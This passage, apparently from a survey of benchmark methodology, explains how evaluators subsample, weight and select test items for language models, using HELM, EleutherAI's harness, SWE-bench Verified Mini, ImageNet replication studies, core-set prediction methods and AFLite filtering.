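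The three repeats can't show how much a score depends on the choice of items, because only the worked examples changed between repeats.

HELM also leaves out whole subjects. It uses five of MMLU's 57: abstract algebra, chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. Together they have only 514 test questions, so the cap never takes effect, but dropping the other subjects removes 96% of MMLU. This is a much larger cut than the cap makes in most scenarios, and the margin of error doesn't account for it because the questions weren't removed at random.

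Even after these cuts, the team could not afford to evaluate all of OpenAI's models as fully as it had planned. It therefore gave every run a priority from 1 to 4 and ran those with priority 1 or 2 on all models. The team acknowledged that the priorities were subjective and published them with its reasons.

Liang, Mai and colleagues later introduced a cheaper version, *HELM Lite*. It drops the altered copies and the search scenario, and uses one set of worked examples instead of three. The team expected individual results to vary more but hoped that the totals would "still be stable". HELM Lite keeps the five MMLU subjects and adds five of the 162 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal questions. The announcement gives efficiency as the reason for using only five tasks, but does not explain why the team chose these five.

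### The cap, the rule, the seed and the list

To repeat a HELM run on the same items, a researcher needs to know the cap on the number of items and the rule for drawing them, for instance at random or from the top of the file. If the draw is random, the researcher also needs the seed, a number that makes the random number generator produce the same sequence every time. None of these details would be needed if the run came with a list of the items used.

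HELM's paper states the cap in an example of its settings and in its discussion of limitations. The appendix on adaptation, which explains how HELM turns a dataset into prompts, describes how HELM picks the worked examples but gives none of the four facts for test items. Elsewhere, the paper gives a selection rule for one dataset, NarrativeQA, which has many questions about each story. HELM randomly picks one question per story.

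Stanford CRFM's documentation page *Reproducing Leaderboards* lists settings for more than a dozen leaderboards. Most have a cap of 1,000, but it is 100 for ToRR, which tests reasoning about tables, and 10,000 for the MMLU leaderboard and for AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. HELM runs each MMLU subject separately, so the cap applies to each subject. The largest subject, professional law, has 1,534 questions, so a cap of 10,000 includes every question in all 57 subjects. A model's "MMLU score on HELM" can be based on 514 questions or about 14,000, depending on the leaderboard.

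The instructions use two different names for the cap on test items. The command that starts a run reads the cap from MAX_EVAL_INSTANCES, which the general script sets to 1,000. The MMLU instructions instead set NUM_EVAL_INSTANCES to 10,000, which the command ignores. Someone who pastes them into the general script would still run with a cap of 1,000 and lose 534 law questions. For ToRR, the same mistake would allow up to ten times as many items as intended. The page does not give the rule for drawing items, the seed or a list of items.

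HELM's source code shows that when a dataset has more test items than the cap allows, the program sets the random seed to 0 and draws a simple random sample without replacement. All models therefore get the same items. A larger cap keeps every item a smaller cap would have kept, so an evaluator can start with 100 items and later extend the run to 1,000.

The items are public too, because the team releases its prompts and the models' answers on HELM's website. Liang and colleagues point out that model developers often don't publish the exact prompts behind their own scores. The HELM team documents all four facts, but in different places, so someone who read only the paper could easily conclude that the team never recorded how it drew its items.

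### Three other cases

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks. The program's limit option takes the first items in each dataset, either a fixed number or a percentage. The program warns users that this option is for testing their setup, not for computing real results. The warning is sensible because builders often leave datasets sorted by subject or source. If Ledger's file began with 1,000 invoicing questions, a limit of 1,000 would test only invoicing.

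The harness also has a seed option, but it doesn't change which items a limited run uses, because the limit always takes the first ones. According to the instructions reproduced in Cerebras' *Downstream Validation using Eleuther Eval Harness*, the harness saves individual items and answers only if the user asks it to. A reader can still work out which items a limited run used if the report gives the limit and the exact version of the dataset.

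SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a real problem in a Python project. The software environments for all 500 take up about 130 gigabytes. Marius Hobbhahn made a 50-task subset, SWE-bench Verified Mini, that needs only 5 gigabytes. Hobbhahn chose the tasks to match the full set in difficulty and in how often models solve them, and published the list. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard uses the subset to compare agents.

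The list shows that the mix of projects also changed. Of the 50 tasks, 25 come from Django, a tool for building websites, and 25 from Sphinx, which produces documentation. The full set covers twelve projects, with 231 tasks from Django and 44 from Sphinx. Sphinx's share has risen from 9% to 50%, and ten projects are missing from the small set. An agent that is good at Sphinx tasks would score higher on the small set than on the full one, even though the two sets match in overall difficulty.

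For HELM Arabic, a leaderboard from December 2025, Stanford drew 1,000 items at random from each subset. Stanford reports both the cap and the selection method here, which HELM's original paper does not do for most of its datasets.

| | Cap | Drawing rule | Seed | List of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's paper | 1,000 | For NarrativeQA; none in the adaptation appendix | None in the adaptation appendix | Points to the public prompts |
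| HELM's leaderboard instructions | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 | No | No | No |
| HELM's code | Set by the user | Random, without replacement | 0 | Saved with each run |
| EleutherAI's harness | Set by the user | First items in the file | Has no effect | Saved on request |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | Match difficulty and solve rates | Unnecessary with the list | Published |
| HELM Arabic | 1,000 per subset | Random | In HELM's code | Saved with each run |

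### How a cap changes the average

Sphinx's share grew because of the way Hobbhahn chose the tasks, but a cap can shift the balance between subjects even when every draw is random. Suppose that a larger edition of Ledger has 6,000 test items in three subsets, and that two models, A and B, have these success rates:

| Subset | Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoicing | 4,000 | 90% | 80% |
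| Payroll | 1,500 | 70% | 80% |
| Fraud | 500 | 50% | 70% |

On all 6,000 items, A would score 81.7% and B 79.2%. A cap of 1,000 per subset leaves 1,000 invoicing items, 1,000 payroll items and all 500 fraud items. Invoicing now makes up 40% of the test instead of 67%, and fraud makes up 20% instead of 8%. A's expected score falls to 74.0% and B's to 78.0%, which puts B ahead. The ranking changes because the cap changes each subject's share of the test, even though each subset is still a fair sample of its subject.

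Evaluators can undo this by weighting each subset's score by its original size:

$$\text{score} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\, p_h$$

Here *N* is the number of items before the cut, $N_h$ is the number of those in subset *h*, and $p_h$ is the model's score on the items it ran from that subset. For A, this gives 0.667 × 90% + 0.25 × 70% + 0.083 × 50%, which is 81.7% again. The weighted score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, compared with 1.0 on the full set. The correction needs the original subset sizes, which no one can work out from the 2,500 remaining items alone.

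The original weights may not be worth restoring. MMLU has 1,534 questions on professional law, 11% of its test set, because that many were available. A cap of 100 per subject would reduce law's share to 1.8%, the same as every other subject. Equal shares could well be a better definition of general knowledge, but because the definition would change, scores from before and after the cap would not be comparable.

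The problem arises only when evaluators pool items from different subsets. If they instead average the three subset scores, each subset counts for a third with or without the cap. A's expected average is 70.0% either way, and the cap only makes the measured average less precise.

HELM does something similar with its mean win rate. Within each scenario, it compares a model with every other model and counts the share of comparisons that it wins. It then averages these shares across scenarios:

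$$\text{MWR}(m) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\text{number of models that } m \text{ beats in scenario } s}{M - 1}$$

where *S* is the number of scenarios and *M* the number of models. Raising the cap in one scenario gives it no extra weight.

A dataset's weight depends on how the builders grouped datasets into scenarios. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) notes that some of this grouping is historical. RAFT, for example, contains several text-classification datasets but counts as one scenario because they came from one earlier benchmark. Each of them therefore has less influence than a dataset that forms its own scenario.

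A cap can still change the mean win rate by chance. A model gets the same credit for leading by a tenth of a point as for leading by twenty points, and a different sample of 1,000 items could easily reverse the smaller lead. The effect on HELM's rankings depends on how close the models' scores are.

### The ImageNet replication

The best-studied example of how item selection can change scores is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its most widely used version has 1,000 categories and 50,000 validation images, and for much of the 2010s researchers measured progress in image recognition by accuracy on those images. Its builders searched the web for pictures of each category and paid online workers to confirm which pictures showed that category.

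In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined whether years of testing on the same images had led the field to overfit. They built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected candidate images from Flickr and showed each one to about ten workers, who picked out the images that contained a given object. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. Images that nearly everyone picks usually show the object clearly, and classifiers tend to find them easy.

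To make the new set as hard as the old one, Recht and colleagues needed selection frequencies for the original images. ImageNet's builders had not published the workers' votes, so the team mixed original images into its own voting tasks. For each category, the team then chose ten new images whose selection frequencies matched the distribution of the originals.

Accuracy on the 10,000 new images was 11 to 14 points lower, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. If researchers had overfitted to the old images, the newest and most heavily tuned classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, but they didn't. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that the classifiers generalized poorly to them.

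They also built two other test sets from the same candidates, using different selection rules:

| Rule for choosing the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets have the same 1,000 categories and come from the same source, and workers checked every image. The choice of selection rule alone moved the average score by almost 14 points, more than the drop the team set out to explain.

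Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. With only about ten votes per image, a selection frequency is a rough estimate, and its likely error depends on where the image came from. To see why, suppose every image is either clear, so that 90% of all workers would pick it, or unclear, so that 50% would. In the original set, 80% of images are clear, while only 40% of the new candidates are.

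Now take an image that 7 out of 10 workers picked. A clear image gets exactly seven votes 5.7% of the time, and an unclear one 11.7% of the time. For an image from the original set, the probability that it is clear is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.057}{0.8 \times 0.057 + 0.2 \times 0.117} \approx 0.66$$

For a new candidate, the same calculation with 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.25. If many more workers voted, the original image would end up at about 76% on average and the new one at about 60%. Matching the two because both got seven votes would therefore replace an easier image with a harder one. Doing this thousands of times produces a harder test set, even though the measured frequencies look the same in both sets.

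Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the selection frequencies and found that the new images had lower frequencies than the originals. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. About two thirds of the apparent failure to generalize therefore came from how the replication had selected its images. The correction depends on a statistical model of the votes, so the size of the bias's effect is less certain than its direction. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting or from differences between the images that selection frequency does not capture.

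Published votes would have shown Recht and colleagues how the original builders applied their rule, including which images they rejected. They would not have prevented this mistake, since ten votes are noisy no matter who collects them. Without the published votes, the team had to infer the selection process from its results, and a small error in doing so made the classifiers seem to fail badly.

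### What a selection record should contain

Most suites could document their cuts on a single page. For the larger edition of Ledger, with a cap of 1,000 per subset, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Ledger |
|---|---|
| Source | Ledger 2.0, test split, with a checksum of the file |
| Size before the cut | 4,000 invoicing, 1,500 payroll, 500 fraud |
| Subsets or items left out | None |
| Drawing rule | At random without replacement, up to 1,000 per subset |
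| Seed and software | Seed 0, with the program's name and version |
| Items used | 2,500 item IDs, with a checksum of each item's text |
| Averaging | Subset scores weighted by original size |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file or a piece of text, and it changes if the contents change. Checksums matter here because builders change benchmarks after release, removing faulty questions or correcting an answer while keeping the old ID.

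The list of items is the most useful entry. A seed reproduces a draw only if the items, their order and the software's method of generating random numbers are all unchanged. If Ledger's builders delete one faulty invoicing question, seed 0 may select a very different set of invoicing items. With the list, an evaluator can run the same items without knowing how they were chosen. The evaluator still needs the rule to work out what those items represent, because a list of IDs doesn't show whether the builders drew them at random or picked them by hand.

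If people or models judged the items before selection, the record should include the judgments for every candidate, even the rejected ones. It should give the number of votes as well as the percentage, because 7 votes out of 10 is much weaker evidence than 70 out of 100.

Benchmark builders who keep their items private can publish a checksum of the list before testing the first model. If they later release the items, anyone can confirm that the list hasn't changed.

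## How few items are enough, and is choosing them better than drawing them at random?

An evaluator who lacks the resources to run a whole test set can draw some of its items at random and report the average score. Another option is to use earlier models' results to pick items that predict the full score well. Random drawing takes little effort and needs no earlier results, so picking items is worthwhile only if it improves the estimate enough to justify the extra work.

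### Two errors in one subsample

Suppose a model would solve 80% of Ledger's 1,000 items, and an evaluator runs 100 of them chosen at random. The model's score on those 100 can differ from both of the quantities that NIST distinguishes: benchmark accuracy, here the score on all 1,000 items, and generalized accuracy, the success rate on the wider pool of similar questions.

The usual standard error measures the uncertainty about generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, statisticians shrink it according to how much of the test set remains unrun:

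$$SE_{\text{full set}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

Here *N* is the size of the full test set and *n* the number of items run. For the model that solves 80%, the 95% margins are:

| Items run | Margin around the score on all 1,000 | Margin around the success rate on the wider supply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.4 points | ±7.8 points |
| 250 | ±4.3 | ±5.0 |
| 500 | ±2.5 | ±3.5 |
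| 1,000 | 0 | ±2.5 |

Most methods for choosing items aim only to estimate a model's accuracy on the full benchmark. Even a method that predicted the full score perfectly from ten items would not remove the 2.5 points in the bottom right corner of the table.

When a subsample is small, its precision hardly depends on the size of the full test set. A hundred items from MMLU's 14,042 give a margin of error of 7.8 points, almost the same as a hundred from Ledger's 1,000. The percentage of a benchmark that was run is therefore a poor guide to precision, since 1% is 140 items for MMLU and two for GPQA Diamond.

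### Comparing two models on the same items

Evaluators often care more about which of two models is better than about either model's score. Suppose model A solves 80% of Ledger's 1,000 items and model B solves 78%. They get the same result on 900 items, so only the other 100 provide evidence about which model is better. Of those 100, A alone solves 60 and B alone solves 40.

If *q* is the share of items on which the models disagree and *d* is the gap between their scores, the standard error of the gap is

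$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{q - d^2}{n}}$$

With *q* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.02, this gives a standard error of 1.0 point. Ignoring the pairing and combining the two models' separate standard errors would give 1.8 points. The paired margin is just under 2 points, so A's lead is barely significant. It would not be significant with the unpaired margin of 3.6 points.

Pairing helps, but a very small subsample can still give the wrong ranking. With 100 items and the same rates, the paired standard error is 3.2 points. The models would disagree on only about ten items, and B would score higher roughly one time in five.

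The formula also gives the number of items needed. A real gap has about an 80% chance of showing up as significant if it is 2.8 standard errors wide. Detecting a two-point gap with 10% disagreement at that rate takes about 1,950 items, nearly twice as many as Ledger has. For a ten-point gap with 20% disagreement, about 150 are enough. The right size for a subsample therefore depends mostly on how close the models' scores are.

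### Cutting HELM by a factor of 400

*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models*, by Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues at IBM Research, tested random subsampling on HELM. They used the results of 37 models on HELM's 16 core scenarios, which have about 65,000 examples, to simulate other versions of the benchmark. In one simulation they redrew the scenarios 1,000 times, with replacement, and in another they redrew the items. Each time they recomputed the model ranking and compared it with the original.

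Redrawing HELM's items changed the results little, but redrawing its 16 scenarios changed them a lot and could easily have produced a different winner. Perlitz and colleagues therefore recommend saving money by cutting items and keeping every scenario. HELM has thousands of items but only 16 scenarios, so dropping even a few scenarios removes much of its variety. The simulation assumes, as Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge, that HELM's builders could have picked other, equally suitable scenarios.

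Stanford CRFM's *Efficient Benchmarking*, a tutorial based on this work, lists how uncertain a model's rank becomes as the number of items falls:

| Items per scenario | 95% interval for the rank | Reduction in computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±5 places | 400 times |
| 20 | ±4 | 200 times |
| 50 | ±3 | 80 times |
| 200 | ±2 | 20 times |
| 1,000 | ±1 | 4 times |
| All | ±1 | None |

Ten items per scenario is a total of only 160 items. The intervals are conservative, and the tutorial reports that no model in the experiments moved more than two places.

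These results look better than the Ledger calculations because HELM's models varied so much in ability. A few items are enough to tell a very weak model from a very strong one, but models next to each other in the ranking often swapped places even when the team used every item. For models two places apart, a quarter of the computing was enough to keep the chance of a swap below 5%. The team concluded that "discussing the top model is pointless". A leaderboard of closely matched models would need many more items than this table suggests.

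Some of the instability at the top came from HELM's use of mean win rate, so choosing different items could not fix it. HELM's top two models changed places depending on whether the comparison included Cohere Medium, a weaker model. The larger Cohere model tended to beat Cohere Medium everywhere, and those extra wins raised its average win rate.

Perlitz and colleagues also got more reliable results from the same amount of computation by pairing each item with one randomly chosen set of worked examples instead of all three, which let them use three times as many items.

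### Flash-HELM

A model in 30th place doesn't need as precise a rank as one competing for first. Perlitz and colleagues used this idea in Flash-HELM, which divides the ranking into five tiers: 1st place, 2nd to 4th, 5th to 9th, 10th to 19th, and 20th or lower. It starts every model on 20 items per scenario and continues only if the model might belong in a higher tier. The later stages use 50, 200 and 1,000 items, and finally all of them.

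Suppose a new model ranks 30th on the first 20 items per scenario. The uncertainty at that stage is four places, so its true rank is unlikely to be better than 26th, and the evaluation stops. A model that ranks 12th might have a true rank of eighth, so it goes on to the next stage. Most of the money is then spent on the models whose exact ranks people care about.

The team tested Flash-HELM on seven models added to HELM after the original analysis. It ranked them close to their full HELM ranks and within the precision set for each tier, using up to 200 times less computing. Seven models are too few to show how often an unlucky start would end a strong model's evaluation early. Stanford's tutorial also works with only one version of one leaderboard, because a new model's rank depends on stored results for the other models.

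### How a core-set predicts the full score

Flash-HELM varies how many items a model gets but still draws them at random. A core-set is a small group of items chosen so that results on it predict results on the full test set. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, describe the general procedure, which for Ledger would go like this:

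1. Run 30 past models on all 1,000 items and record which items each one solved.
2. Use this table to choose, say, 50 items.
3. Learn from the same table how results on the 50 items relate to the score on all 1,000.
4. Run a new model on the 50 items and predict its full score.

This can work because results on different items are related. If every past model either solved both of two invoicing questions or failed both, a new model's result on one is a good guess for its result on the other. Collecting the past results is expensive, so a core-set saves money only if evaluators use it for many new models or already have those results.

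Anchor points, a method from 2024, clusters items that past models answered in similar ways. It keeps the most typical item in each cluster and weights it by the cluster's size, so an item that represents 40 of Ledger's 1,000 items counts for 4% of the predicted score.

Another 2024 method, tinyBenchmarks, uses item response theory to estimate each item's properties from past results, then clusters items with similar properties. It uses a new model's answers on the core-set to estimate the model's ability and its chance of solving each of the other items. The gp-IRT version averages this prediction with a weighted score like the one from anchor points.

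A third method, metabench, draws its core-set from several benchmarks. It divides the range of estimated abilities into bands and picks the item with the most Fisher information for each band, so that some items suit weak models and others suit strong ones. Both tinyBenchmarks and metabench need results from enough past models to estimate the items' properties well.

Bowyer and colleagues treat the whole problem as regression. Their method for choosing items, mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance), uses mutual information, a measure of how much one result reveals about another. It starts with the item whose results reveal the most about the full score. It then repeatedly adds the item with the largest value of

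$$\frac{\text{information about the full score}}{\text{average information about the items already chosen}}$$

An item that every past model solved has a numerator of zero because it gives no information about their scores. A near copy of an item already chosen has a large denominator. In practice, the method tends to pick items of medium difficulty.

To predict the full score, they use ridge regression, which gives each core-set item a weight:

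$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the model solved item *i* and 0 if it didn't. With 30 past models and 50 items, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the past scores perfectly. Ridge regression selects the set that minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty for large weights. Bowyer and colleagues got better predictions from a version that also includes pairs of items, since solving both items in a pair can be more informative than the two results separately.

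### Is the gain in the choosing or the predicting?

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In the first experiment, they randomly chose three quarters of the models as past models and treated the rest as new. In the second, the past models were the worst-performing half and the new models were the best-performing 30%. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

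One of their methods, AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting), takes the plain average of a random draw and corrects it for items that were probably easier or harder than usual. The table gives the average distance in points between predicted and full scores for six of the methods:

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
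|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random draw, ridge regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random draws, ridge regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks (gp-IRT) | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random draw, AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement over a plain random draw came from using regression on past results to predict the score, rather than from choosing the items. For similar models and 50 items, regression cut the error of a random draw from 4.8 points to 2.9. Searching through 10,000 draws for the best one reduced the error by only another 0.2 points. The established methods for choosing items did worse than a random draw with regression, except that gp-IRT did slightly better at 200 items.

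In Zhang and colleagues' results, regression with 50 items did better than a plain random average with 100, which had an average error of 3.3 points. Regression with 100 items tied with the plain average with 200, at 2.1 points. The result at the smaller size doesn't support their conclusion that no method beats a plain random average with twice as many items. Using regression therefore helps about as much as doubling the sample, provided that the new models resemble the past ones.

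If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 2.9 points corresponds to a 95% margin of about 7 points. With any of these methods, fifty items are enough to sort models into broad groups but too few to confirm a two-point lead.

Bowyer and colleagues make a stronger case for choosing items. They tested seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 30 past models and core-sets a tenth the size of each benchmark. Their full method had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 for simply averaging scores on randomly drawn items. The fairest comparison for the selection step is the best of 10,000 random draws with the same kind of regression, which had an error of 1.9 points. Careful selection therefore reduced the error by about 0.3 points, even though taking the best draw is itself a form of selection.

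Their method also ranked models better, putting 8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12% for the plain average. These core-sets mostly had more than 50 items. A tenth of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is about 1,200 items. With very few past models, the method did not reliably identify informative items, and gp-IRT gave smaller errors.

### Why stronger models break the predictions

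Benchmark results attract the most attention when a new model is better than everything before it. For such models, ridge regression on 50 randomly drawn items had an average error of 13.6 points, three times that of the plain average. With 200 items, the regression's error was still 11.1 points, while the plain average's had fallen to 2.0, because the extra items removed noise but not the regression's bias.

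To see the cause, suppose that all 30 past models score between 30% and 60% on Ledger, and the new one would score 85%. The core set may include items that no past model solved. Regression gives those items no weight, because their results never varied, so the new model gets no credit for solving them. The penalty on large weights also pulls predictions toward the past models' average score. A plain average has neither problem, since it counts every solved item equally.

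Bowyer and colleagues found the same failure in their own method. When they chose items using models from the bottom half and tested the top 30%, the method's average error rose from 1.5 to 10.5 points, while the plain average had an error of 3.1 points. The share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order rose to 24%, twice the rate for the plain average. Using models from the bottom 70% instead lowered the error only to 7.6 points.

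Models from unfamiliar families were much less of a problem than stronger models. Bowyer and colleagues held out whole families, such as Qwen or Llama, and used the other models to choose the items. The average error was again 1.5 points. A core-set apparently works for a new developer's model as long as that model scores within the range of the past models.

AIPW avoids most of the damage by learning from the new model's own results. For each new model, it fits a regression that uses the past models' results on an item to predict whether the new model will solve it. It then computes

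$$\text{estimate} = \bar{s}_{\text{run}} + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\bar{g}_{\text{unrun}} - \bar{g}_{\text{run}}\right)$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{run}}$ is the new model's actual average on the items it ran, and the two $\bar{g}$ terms are its predicted averages on the items it didn't run and the ones it did.

Suppose a model solves 76% of 50 random Ledger items. The regression predicts 74% for those items and 79% for the other 950, so the 50 items are probably harder than average. The corrected estimate is 76 + 0.95 × 5, or about 80.8%. If the past results are useless for predicting the new model's results, the regression should give similar averages for both groups, which makes the correction close to zero and the estimate roughly the plain average of the 50 items.

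For stronger models, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the gain was small. With 50 items, its error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the plain average, and with 200 items the difference was negligible. The gain also depends on how closely the new model resembles the past ones. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 images was more accurate on average than a plain average of 100, but less accurate for the classifiers least like the earlier ones.

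Core-sets with regression are therefore a reasonable choice for checking successive versions of a model during training, if earlier models cover the same range of scores. For a model that may score higher than all earlier models, a random draw is safer, with AIPW as an optional improvement.

### Choosing the next item as the test goes on

A fixed core-set gives every model the same items. Adaptive testing, which educational testers have long used on computers, picks each item based on the model's answers so far. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* applies this to language models. After each answer, the method updates its estimate of the model's ability, then picks the item with the most Fisher information at that level. A model that keeps answering correctly therefore gets harder items. Hofmann and colleagues reported more valid and less variable results on MMLU with a fiftieth of the items.

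Strong and weak models answer different questions, and each might solve about half of its own, so their percentages are no longer comparable. Evaluators have to compare estimated abilities instead, which relies on the item response model being roughly right. They also lose much of the benefit of pairing models' results on the same items. The difficulty of an item that no past model solved is largely a guess, which again makes estimates less reliable for unusually strong models.

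*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* also customizes the items for each new model, because fixed core-sets rely on the assumption that a new model will succeed and fail on the same items as past ones, and that assumption is often false.

*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator choose a level of precision instead of a number of items. The method starts by assuming that a new model will do about equally well on items that past models answered in similar ways. At each step it runs the item that should most reduce the uncertainty about the full score. It stops once the estimate has settled and its 95% interval is narrow enough, for example 3 points wide.

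That interval describes only benchmark accuracy, so it shrinks to zero when the model has run every item, however small the benchmark.

Cordero Encinar and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal to Zhang and colleagues. They compared BayesAME with a version that draws items at random but makes predictions in the same way, which separates the benefit of choosing from the benefit of predicting. The table shows their combined error measure, which covers every core-set size and gives extra weight to errors at large sizes. Lower is better, and the numbers are not percentage points:

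| Benchmark and marking | New models | Random items, plain average | Random items, BayesAME's prediction | BayesAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, right or wrong | Similar | 76.5 | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| GPQA, right or wrong | Stronger | 81.7 | 72.7 | 68.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, right or wrong | Similar | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, right or wrong | Stronger | 44.9 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, probabilities | Similar | 27.8 | 17.1 | 13.1 |
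| MMLU-Pro, probabilities | Stronger | 40.8 | 31.1 | 26.8 |

For stronger models on GPQA, prediction cut the error by 11% and choosing the items cut it by another 5%. On MMLU-Pro with ordinary marking, choosing made no difference because BayesAME had switched to drawing items at random, as it does when many items have identical past results. Ten past models, for example, can produce at most 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers across MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 items.

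The last two rows use the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, which gives more detail than marking the answer right or wrong. Choosing items helped more there, cutting the error for stronger models by 14%. But the full score is then an average probability instead of an accuracy, and evaluators can use this version only if they can see the model's probabilities.

The BayesAME paper only partly rebuts Zhang and colleagues, who had already found that one method, AIPW, usually beats a plain average for stronger models. BayesAME improves on AIPW in most of the tests. In both papers, most of the gain comes from prediction, but the BayesAME results show that choosing items can also help, even with stronger models, if the past results are detailed enough.

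### When there are few past results

A new benchmark has few or no past results. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested selection methods using results from only ten past models. With 50 items from GSM8K, anchor points missed the full score by an average of 14.4 points, compared with 3.7 for a random draw, because ten right-or-wrong marks per item were too little information to form sensible clusters. The paper's own method, RepCore, also uses the past models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Its average error was 3.2 points, only half a point better than a random draw, and it needs past models whose internals are open to inspection.

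Past results can also be incomplete, with different models tested on different items. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) compares the content of models' stored responses, so the models don't need to have answered the same items. The paper proves that this is at least as efficient as methods restricted to shared items.

Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, chose items almost entirely from their text. They collected 61,498 items from 35 benchmarks and used a language model to turn each item, together with its answer or tests, into a list of numbers. Items with similar content get similar numbers. They then looked for a core-set *A* that maximizes

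$$f(A) = \sum_{i} \max_{j \in A} \text{similarity}(i, j)$$

The formula scores a core-set by how closely each item in the full collection resembles the nearest chosen item. The first payroll question therefore adds much more than a second invoicing question similar to one already chosen. The formula uses no model results, though the team used some to tune one setting.

On 18 recent models, core-sets of 80 items had an average error of 5.0% relative to each model's true average, compared with 8.4% for a random draw. With 200 items, the errors were 5.3% and 7.9%. Errors within single areas, such as coding or mathematics, were larger (11.3% for core-sets and 17.4% for a random draw, with 200 items), because in the overall average, overestimates in one area can cancel underestimates in another.

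Part of the advantage may come from spreading the items across benchmarks, which a stratified random draw would also do. The main version treated items from different benchmarks as having nothing in common, so each benchmark needed its own representatives. But a version without this rule still beat random drawing, so the rule doesn't explain the whole gain.

Yao and colleagues also tried choosing whole subjects from MMLU, using the results of 5,451 models. Four of the 57 subjects were enough to explain more than 90% of the variation in the others. MMLU's subjects are all multiple-choice exams and have more in common than HELM's scenarios, so this result need not contradict the advice to keep every HELM scenario. Explaining 90% of the variation is also easier when models differ widely. If scores in a subject have a standard deviation of 15 points, the unexplained 10% still leaves a typical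 error of almost 5 points.

The worst of their methods took only the hardest items. With 80 items, its average error was 69%, so a model with a true average of 60% would appear to score about 18%. The items also tended to come from a single benchmark, because the rule did nothing to encourage variety. Very hard items may help separate strong models, but their average is useless as an estimate of the full score.

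## How do benchmark builders select items by difficulty?

Even a core-set that perfectly predicted scores on a saturated benchmark would not separate the leading models. MMLU, for example, was saturated by 2024. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in March 2023, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) noted in *MMLU-Pro* that most of the leading models of early and mid-2024 still scored between 86% and 87%.

Builders who want to tell such models apart need harder items, so they write new ones, remove easy ones or do both. Some benchmarks define hard items as those that models fail, while others define them as those that people fail. These two standards can select very different items.

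### Removing giveaways with AFLite

Some items are easy because their wording reveals the answer. In SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Paid workers wrote the second sentences and often used words such as "nobody" when writing contradictions. A model can learn to rely on these words and ignore the first sentence. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, got 72.0% right when given only the second sentence, compared with about a third for random guessing.

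AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes such items without anyone having to know what the giveaways are. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a set of commonsense puzzles. It works as follows:

1. Train a screening model on a small part of the data, then discard that part. *WinoGrande* used up 6,000 of its 53,000 items this way.
2. Use the screening model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar numbers.
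3. Divide the items at random into two parts. Train a weak classifier on one part and let it predict the answers in the other. Repeat this with many random divisions.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, provided they reach a set threshold.
6. Return to step 3 with the remaining items. Stop when too few of them reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size.

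*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) used a one-pass version of the filter on training data, with 20 random divisions and a threshold of 0.8. If an item lands in the predicted part 10 times and the classifiers get it right 9 times, it scores 0.9 and the filter removes it.

The classifiers are usually linear, so they can only multiply the numbers by fixed weights and add them up. If a classifier that simple can predict an item's answer, the item probably doesn't require much understanding.

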